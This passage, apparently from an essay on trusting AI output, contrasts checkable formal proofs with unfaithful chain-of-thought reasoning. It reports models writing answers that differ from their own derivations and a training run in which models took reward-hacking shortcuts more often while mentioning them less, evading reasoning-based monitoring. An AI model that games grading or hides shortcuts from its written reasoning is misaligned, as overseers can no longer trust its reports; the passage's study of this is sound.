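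A person who runs the checker does not need to know whether the proof's author is honest, or even human. She does have to trust the checker and her computer, and somebody has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. A follower of Agrippa can question all of this, but his doubts would apply equally to a human mathematician's proof, so they are no reason to distrust the AI system in particular.

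A model's account of its own reasoning is much harder to check. The chain of reasoning that many models write before answering is not always a faithful record of how they reached the answer, though readers naturally take it as one. In 42 of the 132 cases where the smaller models in Kelly and colleagues' study failed at simple text procedures, they derived the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer.

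Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the grading put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the solutions (figures quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with "reward hacking" (earning a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61 per cent less frequent, although signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

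Suppose such a model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 solutions, both before and after training. Someone who reads only the reasoning would find about 178 shortcuts before and 127 after, and might conclude that the model had improved. But among the solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, the share that contain one would rise from under 3 per cent to over 8 per cent. Ana has a good reason to reject a solution if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. She should still test the solution if the reasoning mentions none, and test it more carefully if the developers have trained the model to make its reasoning look good.
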